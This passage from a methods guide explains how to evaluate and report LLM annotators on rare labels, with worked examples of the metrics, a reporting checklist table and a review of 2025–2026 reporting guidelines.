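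In the second codebook, which covers statements about European summits, the model used the label "descriptive" too often in all 200 draws. Its precision was 0.59 and its recall 0.82. But only 29% of the sampled statements were descriptive, compared with 60.5% of the corpus. With the same error rates, precision in the corpus would be about 0.84, and the gap between precision and recall would disappear (calculated here). Every draw had equal class sizes, so repeating the draws couldn't reveal this. The audit did find a real defect in the codebook, which gave conflicting instructions for statements about the future.

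A verdict applies to one model with one codebook. When Tai and Li revised a codebook based on Gemma's errors, Gemma's F1 for one class rose by 0.044, but Llama's fell by 0.029. After any revision, the team therefore needs a new evaluation on items it didn't use to write the revision. Tai and Li's rule of thumb is that a revision has to correct about eight documents, without introducing new errors, for a test to have an 80% chance of detecting the gain. If a better prompt would catch another 20% of the positives, the test set needs about 40 positives.

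### What a report should contain

Other people may have different requirements, so a report should let them reach their own verdict.

| Item | Why readers need it |
|---|---|
| The use, the required levels and when the team set them | A level chosen after the scores proves little |
| The four counts for every segment and configuration | Readers can calculate other metrics from them and see how few positives a score depends on |
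| How the team chose the labelled items | In an enriched sample, some rates are wrong without weights |
| Prevalence and flag rate | Together they limit how high sensitivity and precision can be |
| Intervals for the rates that matter | They separate a failure from a lack of data |
| The number of configurations tried, and on which items | The best of many scores is usually too high |
| Human–human agreement, with counts for the positives | False positives in the reference lower even a perfect annotator's score |
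| Segments without positives, and how averages treat them | Software may give these segments a score close to 1 |
| Refusals and unusable answers | Leaving them out can remove the hardest items |

Prevalence and flag rate alone can sometimes rule out an annotator. In the forum post *Reliability check on my own dataset's annotation layer*, the publisher of a small collection of Turkish stories compares five automatic raters with a volunteer, who found a certain stylistic feature in 9 of 100 scenes. Grok flagged no scenes, Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 1, ChatGPT 5.5 flagged 40, a rule-based detector flagged 72 and Claude Fable 5 flagged 78. Since only nine scenes had the feature, Claude's precision was at most 9/78 = 0.12 and Gemini's sensitivity was at most 1/9 = 0.11. These limits treat one volunteer's labels as correct, but changing the metric would not make either rater agree well with those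 labels.

The rule for unusable answers should match what the team would do with such items. For literature screening, Madeyski and colleagues count them as flagged, because a person would have to read those papers. They also report that two of the 24 reviews in one benchmark contained only relevant papers, the opposite of a segment without positives. Any model that flagged anything in those two reviews had a precision of 1 there, and including them raised average precision by 0.05.

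If privacy and copyright allow, the team should also publish the labels themselves. Baumann and colleagues recommend releasing both the human and LLM labels with the analysis code. Readers can then compare configurations item by item, which they can't do with the four counts alone.

### Rewriting a one-line report

Suppose that a paper says only this about its annotator:

> The annotator performed above chance in 14 of 20 segments.

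The same evaluation could be reported like this:

> The LLM annotator labelled 4,000 posts chosen at random from 20 forums. Prevalence was 1.0% and the flag rate was 4.4%. The annotator flagged 18 of 40 positives and 158 of 3,960 negatives. Sensitivity was 0.45 (95% interval 0.31 to 0.60). The interval includes the required level of 0.50, so there is not enough data to tell whether the annotator meets it. Precision was 0.10 (0.07 to 0.16), which meets the required 0.05. Balanced accuracy was 0.71 (0.63 to 0.78). Four forums had no positives, so their sensitivity and balanced accuracy are undefined, and each of the other 16 had too few positives to judge separately. The appendix lists the four counts for each forum. The team tried six prompts on a separate sample, and fixed the prompt, the required levels and the list of forums before scoring this sample. The annotator gave no usable answer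 for three posts, which count as flagged. Two people independently labelled every post. Both marked 30 posts as positive, and they disagreed on 22. A third person accepted 10 of those 22 as positive.

The longer version explains the 14 segments. In ten forums the annotator flagged at least one positive, which was enough for a score above 0.5. The other four had no positives, so the software returned specificity instead of balanced accuracy. An annotator that guessed at the same flag rate would have scored "above chance" in about six forums. The LLM annotator clearly has some skill, but it may well miss more than half of the cases, which readers could not have learned from the single line.

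### Human agreement beside model agreement

In *Auto-Features*, Ventirozos, Nteka and colleagues (2026) show how to report human–human agreement next to the model's. Their corpus links phrases in British car adverts to features in the manufacturer's catalogue for that car. Only about 8% of the possible advert–feature pairs are positive, so they call accuracy uninformative and report precision, recall and F1. Before letting a Gemini model link phrases without human help, they compared it with their human annotators, who chose from about 16 candidate features for each phrase.

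| Comparison | Sample | Cohen's kappa | 95% bootstrap interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 108 tasks | 0.641 | 0.549 to 0.725 |
| A person and the model | 1,301 records | 0.682 | 0.653 to 0.708 |

The model seems to agree with people better than people agree with one another, but the two rows come from different samples, so Ventirozos and colleagues claim only that the model is as reliable as an additional human annotator. Comparing the model with people on just the 108 shared tasks would have been fairer, though less precise.

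They also developed the prompt on the same 1,301 records, which could have inflated the results in the second row. Any inflation was probably small, because kappa was 0.687 over all 5,440 records, most of which were not used to develop the prompt.

The paper also reports that 62 of 118 pairs of human answers matched exactly, and that in 24 of those 62 both people had linked nothing. Reports on rare labels need the same breakdown. Two other language models reviewed 1,000 records that contained links and rejected 1.5% and 2.3% of those links, but the paper acknowledges that nobody checked for links the annotator had missed. The review therefore gives a rough indication of precision but does not measure sensitivity.

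### What published guidelines ask for

Several guidelines from 2025 and 2026 cover LLM annotation, but most barely address rare labels. The one with the broadest backing is GUIDE-LLM, a 14-item checklist for behavioural and social science. Feuerriegel, Barrie and colleagues introduced it as a minimum standard in July in *A reporting checklist for large language models in behavioural science* (2026), after a panel of 80 experts voted on the items. The printed version has a single line about human validation. According to the explanation in the online *GUIDE-LLM* template, researchers should report how they selected the outputs that people reviewed, including whether they oversampled rare events, and how well the reviewers agreed. They aren't asked for prevalence, intervals or counts for each class, so a study could complete every item and report 98% accuracy on 50 random posts, only one of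 which was positive.

McLaren, Cross and colleagues (2026), in *Magic Words or Methodical Work?*, list seven things that political scientists should report, including the model version, the full prompt, the sampling settings and the energy used, but none concerns the labels. Their advice on validation is more useful here. They recommend a few hundred documents stratified across the categories, and a separate test set for anyone who revises prompts.

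The *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) recommend validating LLM labels against human annotators and looking for systematic biases. For a rare label, that validation has to include a check for missed positives.

*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues, 2026) includes a checklist that calls for agreement with bootstrap intervals and for the size and selection of the validation sample. If kappa between prompts or models is below 0.4, people should review the items or the researchers should revise the design. A fixed floor doesn't suit rare labels, because kappa falls as the label becomes rarer. At 2% prevalence, two prompts that each catch 90% of positives and wrongly flag 5% of negatives, with independent errors, would have a kappa of only 0.23 (calculated here). For studies that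 use the labels in a regression, the paper suggests that experts label 5–10% of the corpus. In a corpus of 10,000 texts with 1% prevalence, a random sample of that size would contain about 5 to 10 positives.

*LLM4SCREENLIT* comes closest to what rare labels need, because relevant papers are usually rare in literature screening. It calls for all four counts, confidence intervals when the results come from a sample, and a record of unusable answers. However, Madeyski and colleagues advise against binomial and bootstrap intervals because papers on the same subject aren't independent. This dependence is a good reason not to apply an interval from one review to another. But if a team draws a random sample from a fixed collection to estimate how the model does on the rest, the random draw is enough to justify a Wilson interval.

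Current practice falls well short of these recommendations. Of the 29 screening studies that Madeyski and colleagues examined, 17 reported accuracy and four reported balanced accuracy. Only seven gave all four counts, and four more gave enough information to reconstruct them.
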